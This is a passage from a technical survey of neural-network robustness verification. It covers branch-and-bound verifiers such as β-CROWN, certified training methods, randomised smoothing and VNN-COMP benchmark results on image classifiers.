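On the first three networks, SDP-CROWN's balls were already nearly tight, so the improvement there probably comes from the freely chosen slopes. The affine-image constraint matters more on the last three, although the experiments applied it only to the first layer. It also takes more computation than any other part of each bound. Therefore, when the verifier splits the problem, it keeps the constraint's multipliers fixed at the values it found for the whole problem and computes that part only once.

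The results covered here for SDP-CROWN and the affine-image method are limited to MNIST and CIFAR-10. The largest network in those results has 65,000 neurons, about as many as a single 64-channel layer has on a 32-by-32 image. VGG-16 has about 200 times as many neurons as that network.

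## Splitting the problem into cases

A ReLU needs a relaxation only if its pre-activation can have either sign. Branch and bound treats the two signs as separate cases, dividing a verification problem into subproblems that together cover the whole perturbation set. It then computes a lower bound on the margin for each subproblem. If the bound is above zero, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise, the verifier divides it again. The lowest bound among all the subproblems is a sound bound for the original problem.

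In the two-neuron network, CROWN's upper bound on y is 3 and the true maximum is 2. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of z₁. If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and only the second needs a line:

y ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2.

If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs z₁ itself, so

y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

The bound in the second case is no tighter than before, so the verifier splits that case again, on the sign of z₂. If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = z₁, which is also at most 2. All three final cases have an upper bound of 2, which is exact.

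### Why image verifiers split neurons

A verifier can also split the perturbation set directly, by halving the range of an input. Halving both input ranges of the two-neuron network gives four squares and lowers the bound on y to 2.5. Squares of side s give a bound of 2 + s/2, which approaches 2 with each round of halving but never reaches it.

Halving each of n pixel ranges gives 2^n boxes. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and the number of boxes has 925 digits. Halving only a few ranges tightens the bounds very little. In a fully connected first layer, halving one of the 3,072 ranges shortens a neuron's interval by one part in 6,144 on average. Input splitting therefore works best on problems with few inputs, such as small control systems.

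Splitting an unstable ReLU neuron produces two subproblems, whatever the size of the image, and removes that neuron's relaxation error. The number of possible cases depends on the number of unstable neurons instead of the number of pixels. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, a split only shortens the input interval, so some error remains.

### Adding the split to the backward pass

Fixing a neuron's sign also excludes part of the perturbation set, but CROWN's closed form still minimises over all of it. This can make a bound worse. Before any split, slopes of 0 gave y a lower bound of 0. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron's slope has to be 1, and CROWN gets

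y ≥ z₁ + αz₂ ≥ −2

for every α. The minimum occurs at an input where z₁ is −2, which the case rules out.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, corrects this with one multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. For a split z ≥ 0 it adds −βz to the margin, and for z ≤ 0 it adds βz. Neither term is ever positive within the subproblem, so the bound stays sound, as it does with GCP-CROWN's cuts. In the example, α = 0 and β = 1 give

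y ≥ z₁ − z₁ = 0,

which is exact. In the backward pass, the coefficient of a split neuron changes from Aⱼdⱼ to Aⱼdⱼ − βⱼ or Aⱼdⱼ + βⱼ, and everything else stays the same. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes. Wang and colleagues proved that, with fixed intermediate bounds and the best α and β, the result equals that of the triangle program with the split constraints added.

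The multipliers also let the verifier detect contradictory cases. Suppose loose intervals make the neuron z₃ = y + 0.5 appear unstable, and the verifier creates a case with z₃ ≤ 0. No input belongs to this case, because y is never negative. The added term βz₃ is at least 0.5β everywhere, so the bound rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier can discard the case as soon as the bound passes zero. The earlier method of Xu and colleagues lacked these multipliers and needed a linear programming solver to find contradictions.

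With these multipliers, branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign in a case, the network is linear there, and optimising β gives the exact minimum.

### Many subproblems at once

A GPU can bound many subproblems in parallel. In each round, β-CROWN takes a batch of unsolved subproblems, splits each in two, and bounds the new subproblems together. It removes those with positive bounds and stores the rest. It also runs the real network on the image that minimises each linear bound, and stops if that image is a counterexample. If the claim is true, the verifier must eventually solve every stored subproblem, so a large batch wastes little work.

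Memory limits the batch size. On a 24-gigabyte GPU, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 for small CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers, but only 10 for a network with four and 8 for a residual network. At a batch size of 8, the verifier needs 512 rounds to split as many subproblems as one round of 4,096 would. Smaller batches fit in memory but leave more of the GPU idle. The program also stops if the number of stored subproblems reaches a set maximum.

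β-CROWN can recompute all intermediate bounds for every subproblem, but Wang and colleagues found this too slow. They computed these bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards changed only the intervals of neurons that had been split. The bounds were looser, but the verifier could examine many more subproblems in the same time.

### Results in 2021

The main test in 2021 used three CIFAR-10 networks, none with more than about 7,000 neurons. Each network had 100 properties to verify, with a one-hour limit for each property. The table gives the mean time and the share of properties that reached the limit. Wang and colleagues took the figures in the first two rows from earlier work, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap.

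| Method for bounding subproblems | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| CROWN without split constraints | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| β-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

Splitting also helped on an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, where a single pass of CROWN verified only 1 per cent of the images. β-CROWN, which uses splitting, verified 70.5 per cent, in an average of 21 seconds per image. SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier, had reached 43.4 per cent but took two to three hours per property. On a CIFAR-10 network with wider layers, splitting raised verified accuracy from 21.5 to 46.5 per cent, still below the 65 per cent of images that resisted attack.

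### Why the search stalls

The number of subproblems grows exponentially with the gap the splits have to close. Suppose each split raises the bound by slightly more than 0.05 in both halves. If the first bound is −1, the search has to go 20 levels deep, which takes about a million splits. If it is −2, the search has to go 40 levels deep, which takes about a trillion. On the Base network, β-CROWN processed about 1,760 branches per second. At that rate, a million splits take ten minutes and a trillion take 20 years.

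Thousands of unstable neurons make this worse, because the relaxation error is spread among them and each split removes only a small part of it. The most useful splits usually come first, so later ones tend to raise the bound less.

Successful searches are often short. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) ran β-CROWN on 200 CIFAR-100 problems, and those that β-CROWN proved needed an average of 1,536 subproblems. A balanced search of that size is only about ten splits deep. If about ten levels of splits don't tighten the bounds enough for a proof, more time may not help much, because each further level doubles the work.

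### Choosing which neuron to split

Choosing the right neuron to split can make the search much smaller. BaBSR, a widely used rule, estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. Part of its score is the constant that a neuron's upper line contributes to the bound, which is the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient times −ul/(u − l). Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, bounds the subproblems each would produce, and picks the candidate that improves the bound most.

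On the Base network, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds. On the Deep network, the number of branches fell from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds, probably because the trial splits took up most of the time saved.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) presents a newer rule based on the image that minimises the linear bound, where the proof failed. If the network classifies that image correctly, the negative bound there must come from relaxation error. The rule measures the error of each neuron's line at that image, weights it by the neuron's coefficient, and splits the neuron with the largest weighted error. Finding the image takes almost no extra time because CROWN's closed form already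 identifies it.

In their example, two neurons have equal weight. Neuron A has the interval [−2, 18] and neuron B has [−4, 4]. At the image in question, A's pre-activation is 8 and B's is 0. A's upper line is 1 too high there and B's is 2 too high. B is therefore the better neuron to split, although its interval is much narrower.

This example is a good argument against choosing the widest interval, but a weaker one against BaBSR. Part of BaBSR's score, −ul/(u − l), is 1.8 for A and 2 for B, so it also favours B. If B's interval were [−3, 3], this value would be 1.5 and would favour A, even though B's error at the image would still be larger (1.5 against 1). Li and colleagues added their rule to α,β-CROWN and report smaller searches and shorter times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with established rules.

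### Tightening the hidden layers during the search

Better branching leaves the intermediate bounds as loose as they were before the first split. Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, tightens them during the search without repeating the backward passes. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while recomputing the intervals from stored linear functions takes 0.3 seconds.

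The method therefore keeps the linear functions of the pixels that CROWN produced for the unstable neurons in its first passes. Storing them for 1,600 neurons and a CIFAR-10 image takes about 39 megabytes. The method also uses them to turn each split into a constraint on the image. If z ≤ g·x + h for every image, a subproblem with z ≥ 0 can contain only images for which g·x + h ≥ 0.

A failed bound on the output provides another constraint. To prove y < 2.5 in the two-neuron network, CROWN starts from y ≤ x₁ + 2. This already proves the claim wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remain. On this smaller box, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−0.5, 2], their upper lines are 0.8z + 0.4, and

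y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the claim without splitting a neuron.

Shrinking the box in this way is called relaxed clipping. To find a pixel's new limit, the verifier sets all the other pixels to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy. It then recomputes every stored interval on the smaller box. However, clipping rarely shrinks the box when there are thousands of pixels. A constraint can shorten a pixel's range only if it leaves a smaller part of the range of g·x + h than that pixel controls. In a CIFAR-10 image, a single pixel value controls about 1/3,072 of that range on average.

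Complete clipping avoids this problem by applying the constraint directly to a neuron's bounds. Suppose the two-neuron network has another first-layer neuron, z₄ = x₁ + x₂/2 − 1, with the interval [−2.5, 0.5]. In the case z₁ ≤ 0, x₂ is at most −x₁, so z₄ is at most x₁/2 − 1, and therefore at most −0.5. The constraint therefore makes z₄ inactive too. Each neuron stabilized this way halves the maximum number of remaining cases.

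For one constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, the smallest value of a linear function a·x + c on the box equals the maximum over β ≥ 0 of

min over the box of (a + βg)·x + c + βh.

This is a concave, piecewise linear function of β, and its slope changes only where some aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. Sorting those points gives the exact maximum in about n log n steps for n pixels. For several constraints, the program optimises one multiplier at a time, which gives a sound bound that may not be the tightest. In a test on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, this method took 0.0028 seconds per call, compared with 2.5 seconds for a linear programming solver, and its mean error was 0.00085.

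Applying complete clipping to every neuron takes too long. On CIFAR-100, clipping only the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer took an average of 24.3 seconds and 640 subproblems per problem. Clipping every neuron reduced the number of subproblems to 521 but increased the time to 36.5 seconds.

### Gains on images and on control tasks

The next table gives the number of properties proved for image networks with and without clipping, all on the same hardware. BICCOS is the version of the verifier that derives cuts from solved subproblems. The last column gives the number of problems that attacks did not refute.

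| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small networks (oval22) | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

The searches became much smaller. On CIFAR-100, β-CROWN's average fell from 1,536 subproblems per proved problem to 153. The increase in the number of proofs was modest by comparison. Part of the gain may also depend on settings, because BICCOS proved 125 CIFAR-100 problems in its own paper, four more than in this comparison, out of the same total. On a small vision transformer with 76,000 parameters, clipping raised the share of proved properties from 59 to 61 per cent and cut the average time from 22 to 11 seconds.

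The largest reductions come from control tasks, where there are few inputs and the verifier splits their ranges. On a set of stability proofs for neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96 per cent, from 142 million to 5.3 million. Total time fell by only 27 per cent, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each subproblem took longer. Both versions proved the same 40 properties. On a harder task with a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping, but finished in 22 hours with complete clipping. These results are weak evidence about images, which have too many inputs for this kind of search.

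### When time runs out

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time and memory. If it stops early, it can return the lowest bound among the subproblems that remain. That bound is sound, and Wang and colleagues used it to get stronger results than one-pass verifiers within a few minutes. But a negative bound proves neither that the network is robust nor that an adversarial example exists. Solving 99 per cent of the subproblems doesn't make robustness 99 per cent likely either, because a counterexample could be in any of the others.

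On CIFAR-100, even the best combination in the table left 37 of the 168 unrefuted problems undecided. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that all branch-and-bound verifiers, including their own, were limited to networks far smaller than those used for ImageNet, the standard large photograph dataset.

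## Training networks to be verifiable, and proving narrower claims

The user of a verifier can often change the network or the claim to be proved. Certified training produces networks on which even interval bounds are tight. The user can also narrow the claim to cover fewer images, a modified classifier or only random noise.

### Putting the bounds into the loss

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

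log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ)),

where mᵢ is the margin over wrong class i. Adversarial training minimises the same loss on an image that PGD has found, which gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training replaces each margin with the lower bound that a verifier computes for it. Because the loss falls whenever a margin rises, the result is an upper bound on the loss of every image in the set.

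IBP uses only multiplication, addition and maxima, so backpropagation can differentiate its bounds with respect to the weights. Gradient descent then raises the bounds both by making the network more robust and by making the bounds tighter.

For example, subtract a threshold b from both pre-activations of the two-neuron network:

y = ReLU(z₁ − b) + ReLU(z₂ − b).

For b between 0 and 2, the true maximum is 2 − b and IBP's upper bound is 4 − 2b. If the network is trained to lower the upper bound on y, gradient descent increases b, and the gap between the two values shrinks. At b = 2 both neurons are inactive and IBP is exact, but the network is useless because y is 0 for every input. Certified training has to tighten the bounds without losing too much of what the network can compute.

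### The CROWN-IBP schedule

At the start of training, IBP's intervals are so wide that training on them alone often diverges. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues therefore started with tighter bounds and gradually replaced them. Their lower bound on each margin is

(1 − β)·(IBP bound) + β·(CROWN-IBP bound),

which is sound because it is a weighted average of two sound bounds. The full loss gives weight κ to the ordinary loss and 1 − κ to the loss computed from these bounds.

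After a few epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training, ε rises gradually from 0 to its full value. Over the same period, β usually falls from 1 to 0. In most runs, κ falls from 1 to 0.5 or 0. Training therefore begins with tight bounds on small perturbations and ends with plain IBP on large ones.

One reason to end with the looser method is that training on linear bounds alone restricts the weights too much. In a small MNIST network trained that way, Zhang and colleagues found that the second layer's weights did not grow, and began to shrink when ε reached about 0.2. The verified error started to climb at about the same time. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite a second explanation, that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. Under CROWN's adaptive rule, for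 example, a tiny change in a weight can switch a neuron's lower slope from 0 to 1, which makes the bound jump.

The linear bounds are worth keeping for small perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training and reached a verified error of 46.03 per cent, compared with 55.19 per cent for their best IBP run. At ε = 8/255, where β fell to 0, their verified error was 66.94 per cent, compared with 70.81 per cent for IBP.

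The choice of κ trades ordinary accuracy against verified accuracy. In the 8/255 run with κ at 0 throughout, the verified error was 66.94 per cent and the network misclassified 54.02 per cent of unmodified images. When κ fell from 1 to 0.5 instead, the network misclassified only 45.47 per cent of unmodified images, but the verified error rose to 69.55 per cent.

### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP's backward pass needs one row per wrong class, which is 9 rows for each CIFAR-10 image, 199 for Tiny ImageNet and 999 for ImageNet, and training repeats the pass for every image in every epoch. In 2020, Kaidi Xu and colleagues removed this dependence on the number of classes with loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each margin separately.

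The loss is the logarithm of S = 1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ). The exponential function is convex, so over a known range of mᵢ a chord lies above it:

exp(−mᵢ) ≤ pᵢ − qᵢmᵢ,  with qᵢ > 0.

IBP can supply the ranges. Adding up the chords gives

S ≤ 1 + Σᵢ pᵢ − Σᵢ qᵢmᵢ.

The last sum is a single linear function of the scores, so the backward pass needs only one row, however many classes there are. The logarithm of the resulting bound on S is an upper bound on the loss.

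auto_LiRPA's *Examples* puts the speed-up at about 50 times, with much lower memory use. The documentation describes loss fusion as essential for training with linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet and on downscaled ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. It matters less for methods that train with IBP alone, where adding classes enlarges only the last layer.

### Inactive neurons

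IBP training leaves most neurons inactive, probably because an inactive neuron passes no uncertainty to the next layer. This makes the network easier to verify, but Lyu and colleagues point out that gradients can't pass through inactive neurons, which may stop parts of the network from learning, and that a layer of mostly zeros can represent less.

Lyu and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a different activation function, ParamRamp. It is a leaky ReLU that is also flat, or nearly flat, above a point r, which training adjusts separately for each neuron. A neuron can then block perturbations at either end of its range, and its output at the upper end isn't zero. With CROWN-IBP training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ParamRamp lowered the verified error from 66.94 to 65.19 per cent and the error on unmodified images from 54.02 to 51.94 per cent.

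On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, a ParamRamp network reached a verified error of 82.94 per cent, or a verified accuracy of 17.06 per cent. Lyu and colleagues believed this was the lowest verified error anyone had achieved as of 2021.

### The best results in 2026

Newer methods combine adversarial training with a small amount of IBP. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α)·(loss on the attacked image) + α·(IBP loss).

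The first term is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and the second is an upper bound, so the sum may lie on either side of the true value. That doesn't affect soundness, because a verifier with branch and bound checks the finished network. Another method, SABR, computes IBP bounds on a smaller box around the attacked image.

The two most recent methods add a teacher, a network of the same design that has already had adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which trains the new network to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, instead trains the new network's output probabilities on the attacked image to match the teacher's on the original, and adds the IBP loss with weight α. Each training step takes about as much compute as adversarial training and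 IBP together, plus one run of the teacher.

The table is based on the comparison Melis and colleagues published in June 2026. Each pair gives accuracy on unmodified images followed by verified accuracy. SortNet has an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, and the others are ReLU networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
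| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest verified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, only 0.31 percentage points above CC-Dist. A second AD-CERT run, with one setting left untuned, reached a verified accuracy of 27.68 per cent. CC-Dist also classifies 3.7 points more of the unmodified images correctly, so it may be the better choice for many uses. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods themselves with the same teacher, AD-CERT's lead grew to 4.1 points. However, they used settings chosen for AD-CERT and acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-Dist.

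On downscaled ImageNet at ε = 1/255, De Palma reports 14.12% verified accuracy and 28.62% ordinary accuracy, both averaged over six runs. These networks have only seven layers and take images at most 64 pixels wide.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Comparing each AD-CERT network with its teacher shows what a network loses when it is trained to be verifiable. The last two columns give the share of images on which the AD-CERT network resisted AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks) and the share on which the verifier proved it robust.

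| Dataset and ε | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy | Resisted attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

In each row, the last two columns differ by at most 3.3 percentage points, so a perfect verifier could add no more than that. Loose bounds are now only a small problem on these networks. The larger losses are in accuracy, and they increase with ε. On downscaled ImageNet, one of De Palma's networks classified 28.17 per cent of unmodified images correctly, compared with 40.30 per cent for its teacher.

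The teachers are much harder to verify. Melis and colleagues tried ten images per teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and verified none. De Palma tested 500 images per teacher and verified none for two teachers, 1.2 per cent for a third, and 17.4 per cent for the Tiny ImageNet teacher. An adversarially trained network can therefore sometimes be verified on a share of images, at least when ε is small.

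### Changing only a few pixels

If a developer can't retrain the network, shrinking the perturbation set may still make a proof possible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark for a full-size VGG-16 with 138 million parameters. Some of the benchmark's problems perturb one randomly chosen pixel, and others perturb all 150,528 brightness values.

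One pixel can affect only a small part of the early layers. The figures below, calculated from the filter sizes and strides, give the largest number of neurons that one pixel can influence.

| Layer | Neurons within reach of one pixel | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 1,600 | 0.05% |
| conv2_2 | 6,272 | 0.4% |
| conv3_3 | 25,600 | 3% |
| conv4_3 | 73,728 | 18% |
| conv5_3 | 86,528 | 86% |

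When only some pixels can change, neurons that don't depend on them keep the values they have on the original image, so they are stable and need no relaxation. Neurons that do depend on them have narrower intervals than they would if every pixel could change, because most of the pixel values they depend on are fixed. Splitting the input also becomes practical, since halving the range of each of one pixel's three colour values gives only eight boxes.

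Such a proof covers one position in one photograph. Proving that no change to a single pixel in a 224-by-224 image can change the answer takes 50,176 proofs, and covering every pair of pixels takes about 1.26 billion. None of these proofs would rule out an attack that changes every pixel slightly.

### Perturbing the inputs of an image generator

A generator can vary the whole image through only a few inputs. In the cGAN benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the generator takes five numbers and produces a camera image of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance to the vehicle, and the other four control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator while all five inputs vary within small ranges. The images measure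 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

With five inputs, forward linear bounds need only five columns per matrix, and splitting every input range in half gives 32 boxes. However, the generator adds layers, each of which can loosen the bounds. The largest networks in the benchmark have 68 million parameters.

Another benchmark, LinearizeNN, uses this approach for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the environment.

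These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs. They may not cover a real photograph of the same scene, or a generated image with a little noise added. If the generator never produces images with rain, the proof doesn't cover rainy scenes. The cGAN benchmark also has no independent check that the generated vehicle appears at the requested distance, so the two networks could be consistent with each other and both be wrong.

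### Other kinds of guarantee

Several other methods can handle larger networks because they avoid linear relaxations or prove a weaker claim. They differ in what they guarantee and which classifier the guarantee applies to.

| Method | What the guarantee says | Which classifier it covers | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN with branch and bound | No image in the perturbation set changes the answer | The network itself | Deterministic, apart from rounding |
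| Lipschitz bound | The same, usually for an ℓ2 ball | A network designed or trained for this | Deterministic, apart from rounding |
| Randomised smoothing | The same, usually for an ℓ2 ball | The smoothed classifier | A chosen confidence, such as 99.9% |
| Probabilistic branch and bound | Random noise rarely breaks the property | The network itself | High confidence if it estimates probabilities by sampling |
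| Conformal prediction | The next random input is unlikely to break the property | Any network | Probabilistic |

A network is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance r moves its output by at most Lr. With ℓ2 distances, each margin can change by at most √2·Lr, so every image within r is safe if the original image's margins exceed that amount. Checking the margins takes one run of the network. It is hard to keep L small without losing accuracy. In the earlier ℓ2 experiments, such bounds were useful only on networks trained to have small stretch factors.

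Kai Hu and colleagues extended Lipschitz certificates to full-size ImageNet in 2023. SortNet applies Lipschitz certificates to ℓ∞ distances. Its verified accuracy is the highest in the table for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but lower than plain IBP's on Tiny ImageNet.

According to De Palma, both Lipschitz methods and randomised smoothing work best for ℓ2 perturbations. An ℓ2 guarantee can look stronger than it is on a large image. Changing all 150,528 brightness values of a full-size photograph by one step (1/255) is an ℓ2 change of 1.52. A certified radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of only a third of a step, although it also covers a change of 127 steps in a single value.

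### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an existing network into a new classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class. Suppose the network gives that class with probability at least p, where p is above one half. If the image moves by an ℓ2 distance r, the probability can fall no lower than

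Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, so the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it needs no coefficient matrices and works at any depth. It needs many runs because p, the probability that a noisy copy of the image gets the predicted class, has to be estimated by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the lower bound on p at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

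Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used smoothing in 2019 to certify 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Diffusion models take a lot of computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a certified classifier that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based ones, with competitive certified accuracy on ImageNet.

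These percentages aren't comparable with the verified accuracies of AD-CERT or CC-Dist, because the perturbations differ and the guarantee doesn't apply to the original network. A user who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original network to save time has no guarantee.

### Bounding the chance of failure

A user worried about sensor noise rather than attacks may need only a bound on how often the network fails. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) add Gaussian noise to the image and try to prove that the margin stays positive with at least a given probability, such as 95 per cent.

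Their method starts from CROWN's linear bound, f(x) ≥ g·x + k. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every brightness value, the right side is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖g‖₂. It is positive with at least 95 per cent probability if

g·x₀ + k ≥ 1.645·σ‖g‖₂.

The worst-case proof for an ℓ∞ ball needs g·x₀ + k to exceed ε‖g‖₁, and ‖g‖₁ can be 388 times ‖g‖₂ on a full-size colour image. Random noise is therefore much easier to tolerate than an attack of similar size. However, the linear bound must hold throughout a region containing almost all of the noise, so the method still needs intermediate bounds, and their looseness makes the final bound looser.

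If the first bound is inconclusive, BaB-prob splits neurons and adds up the probability bounds of the resulting cases. It estimates these probabilities by sampling, with confidence above 99.99 per cent on nearly all problems. On a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers of 16 channels, it settled 70 per cent of problems within two minutes, compared with about 17 per cent for a method that uses linear bounds without splitting. On the competition's CIFAR-100 problems, the figures were 57 and 49 per cent. The input-splitting verifier of Boetius, Leue and Sutter did better on problems with only four or five inputs. Wang and Tsiotras tested networks with at most 3,072 inputs, far fewer than full-size ImageNet images require.

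Conformal prediction needs only samples. Suppose a user draws 999 random images from the perturbation set and records the lowest margin. The chance that another image drawn the same way has a lower margin is at most 1 in 1,000. Kaulen and colleagues describe a version of this in the verifier NNV, which uses it because it scales better to large networks and inputs.

An attacker doesn't choose images at random, so even a very low failure rate doesn't rule out a successful attack.

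## What verifiers prove on large images today

The annual competition VNN-COMP offers the best comparison of verifiers on image networks because its organisers run every tool on the same problems and on machines of equal cost. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved every problem on a full-size VGG-16 but left more than a third of the problems on much smaller CIFAR-100 classifiers unsolved. The 2026 competition kept these benchmarks and changed how the organisers check counterexamples.

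### How the competition works

A problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related problems form a benchmark, and their time limits can total at most six hours. The 200 CIFAR-100 problems have a limit of 100 seconds each, while the limits for the 18 VGG-16 problems can average up to 20 minutes.

Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines. Two have GPUs, one with 16 gigabytes of memory and the other with 24. The third has no GPU but has 256 gigabytes of main memory. The results therefore come from machines with far less GPU memory than the 80 gigabytes LeCates and Wu used.

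A tool earns 10 points for each proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. Timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown" score nothing. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives VGG-16's 18 problems the same weight as Tiny ImageNet's 200.

The organisers check counterexamples but not proofs. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the counterexample does violate the property, they count the claimed proof as wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can earn full points. Kaulen and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to have proofs that a separate program can check.

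### Results by number of varying inputs

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the 2025 image benchmarks. The last column gives the next-best tool and the number of problems it settled, by proof or counterexample. That column leaves out NNV, whose answers may carry only a probabilistic guarantee.

| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Perturbation | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved | Next-best tool |
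|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace | About 1.2 million | Not described | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | PyRAT, 6 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Up to 150,528 | ℓ∞, from one pixel to all | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 | nnenum, 15 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | ℓ∞, ε from 1 to 15 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 | None |
| Tiny ImageNet ResNet | 9,408 | ε not stated | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 | NeuralSAT, 153 |
| Yolo object detector | 8,112 | Size not stated | 72 | 61 | 0 | 11 | NeuralSAT, 52 |
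| MetaRoom | 5,376 | Pixel ranges from a small camera movement | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 | NeuralSAT, 99 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 3,072 | ε not stated | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 | NeuralSAT, 112 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 | PyRAT, 83 |
| cGAN image generator | 5 | Ranges for the generator's inputs | 21 | 9 | 12 | 0 | PyRAT and NeuralSAT, 21 |

The competition's summary probably contains a copying error for Yolo. It lists 1 to 308 inputs and 22,000 to 37 million parameters, almost the same figures as for NN4Sys, a benchmark about database and video-streaming software. The Yolo benchmark has only one network, so it can't have a range of sizes, and its description gives an input of 3 × 52 × 52, or 8,112 values. For Tiny ImageNet, the summary lists 9,408 inputs, which matches a 56-by-56 colour image, but the description gives 64 by 64.

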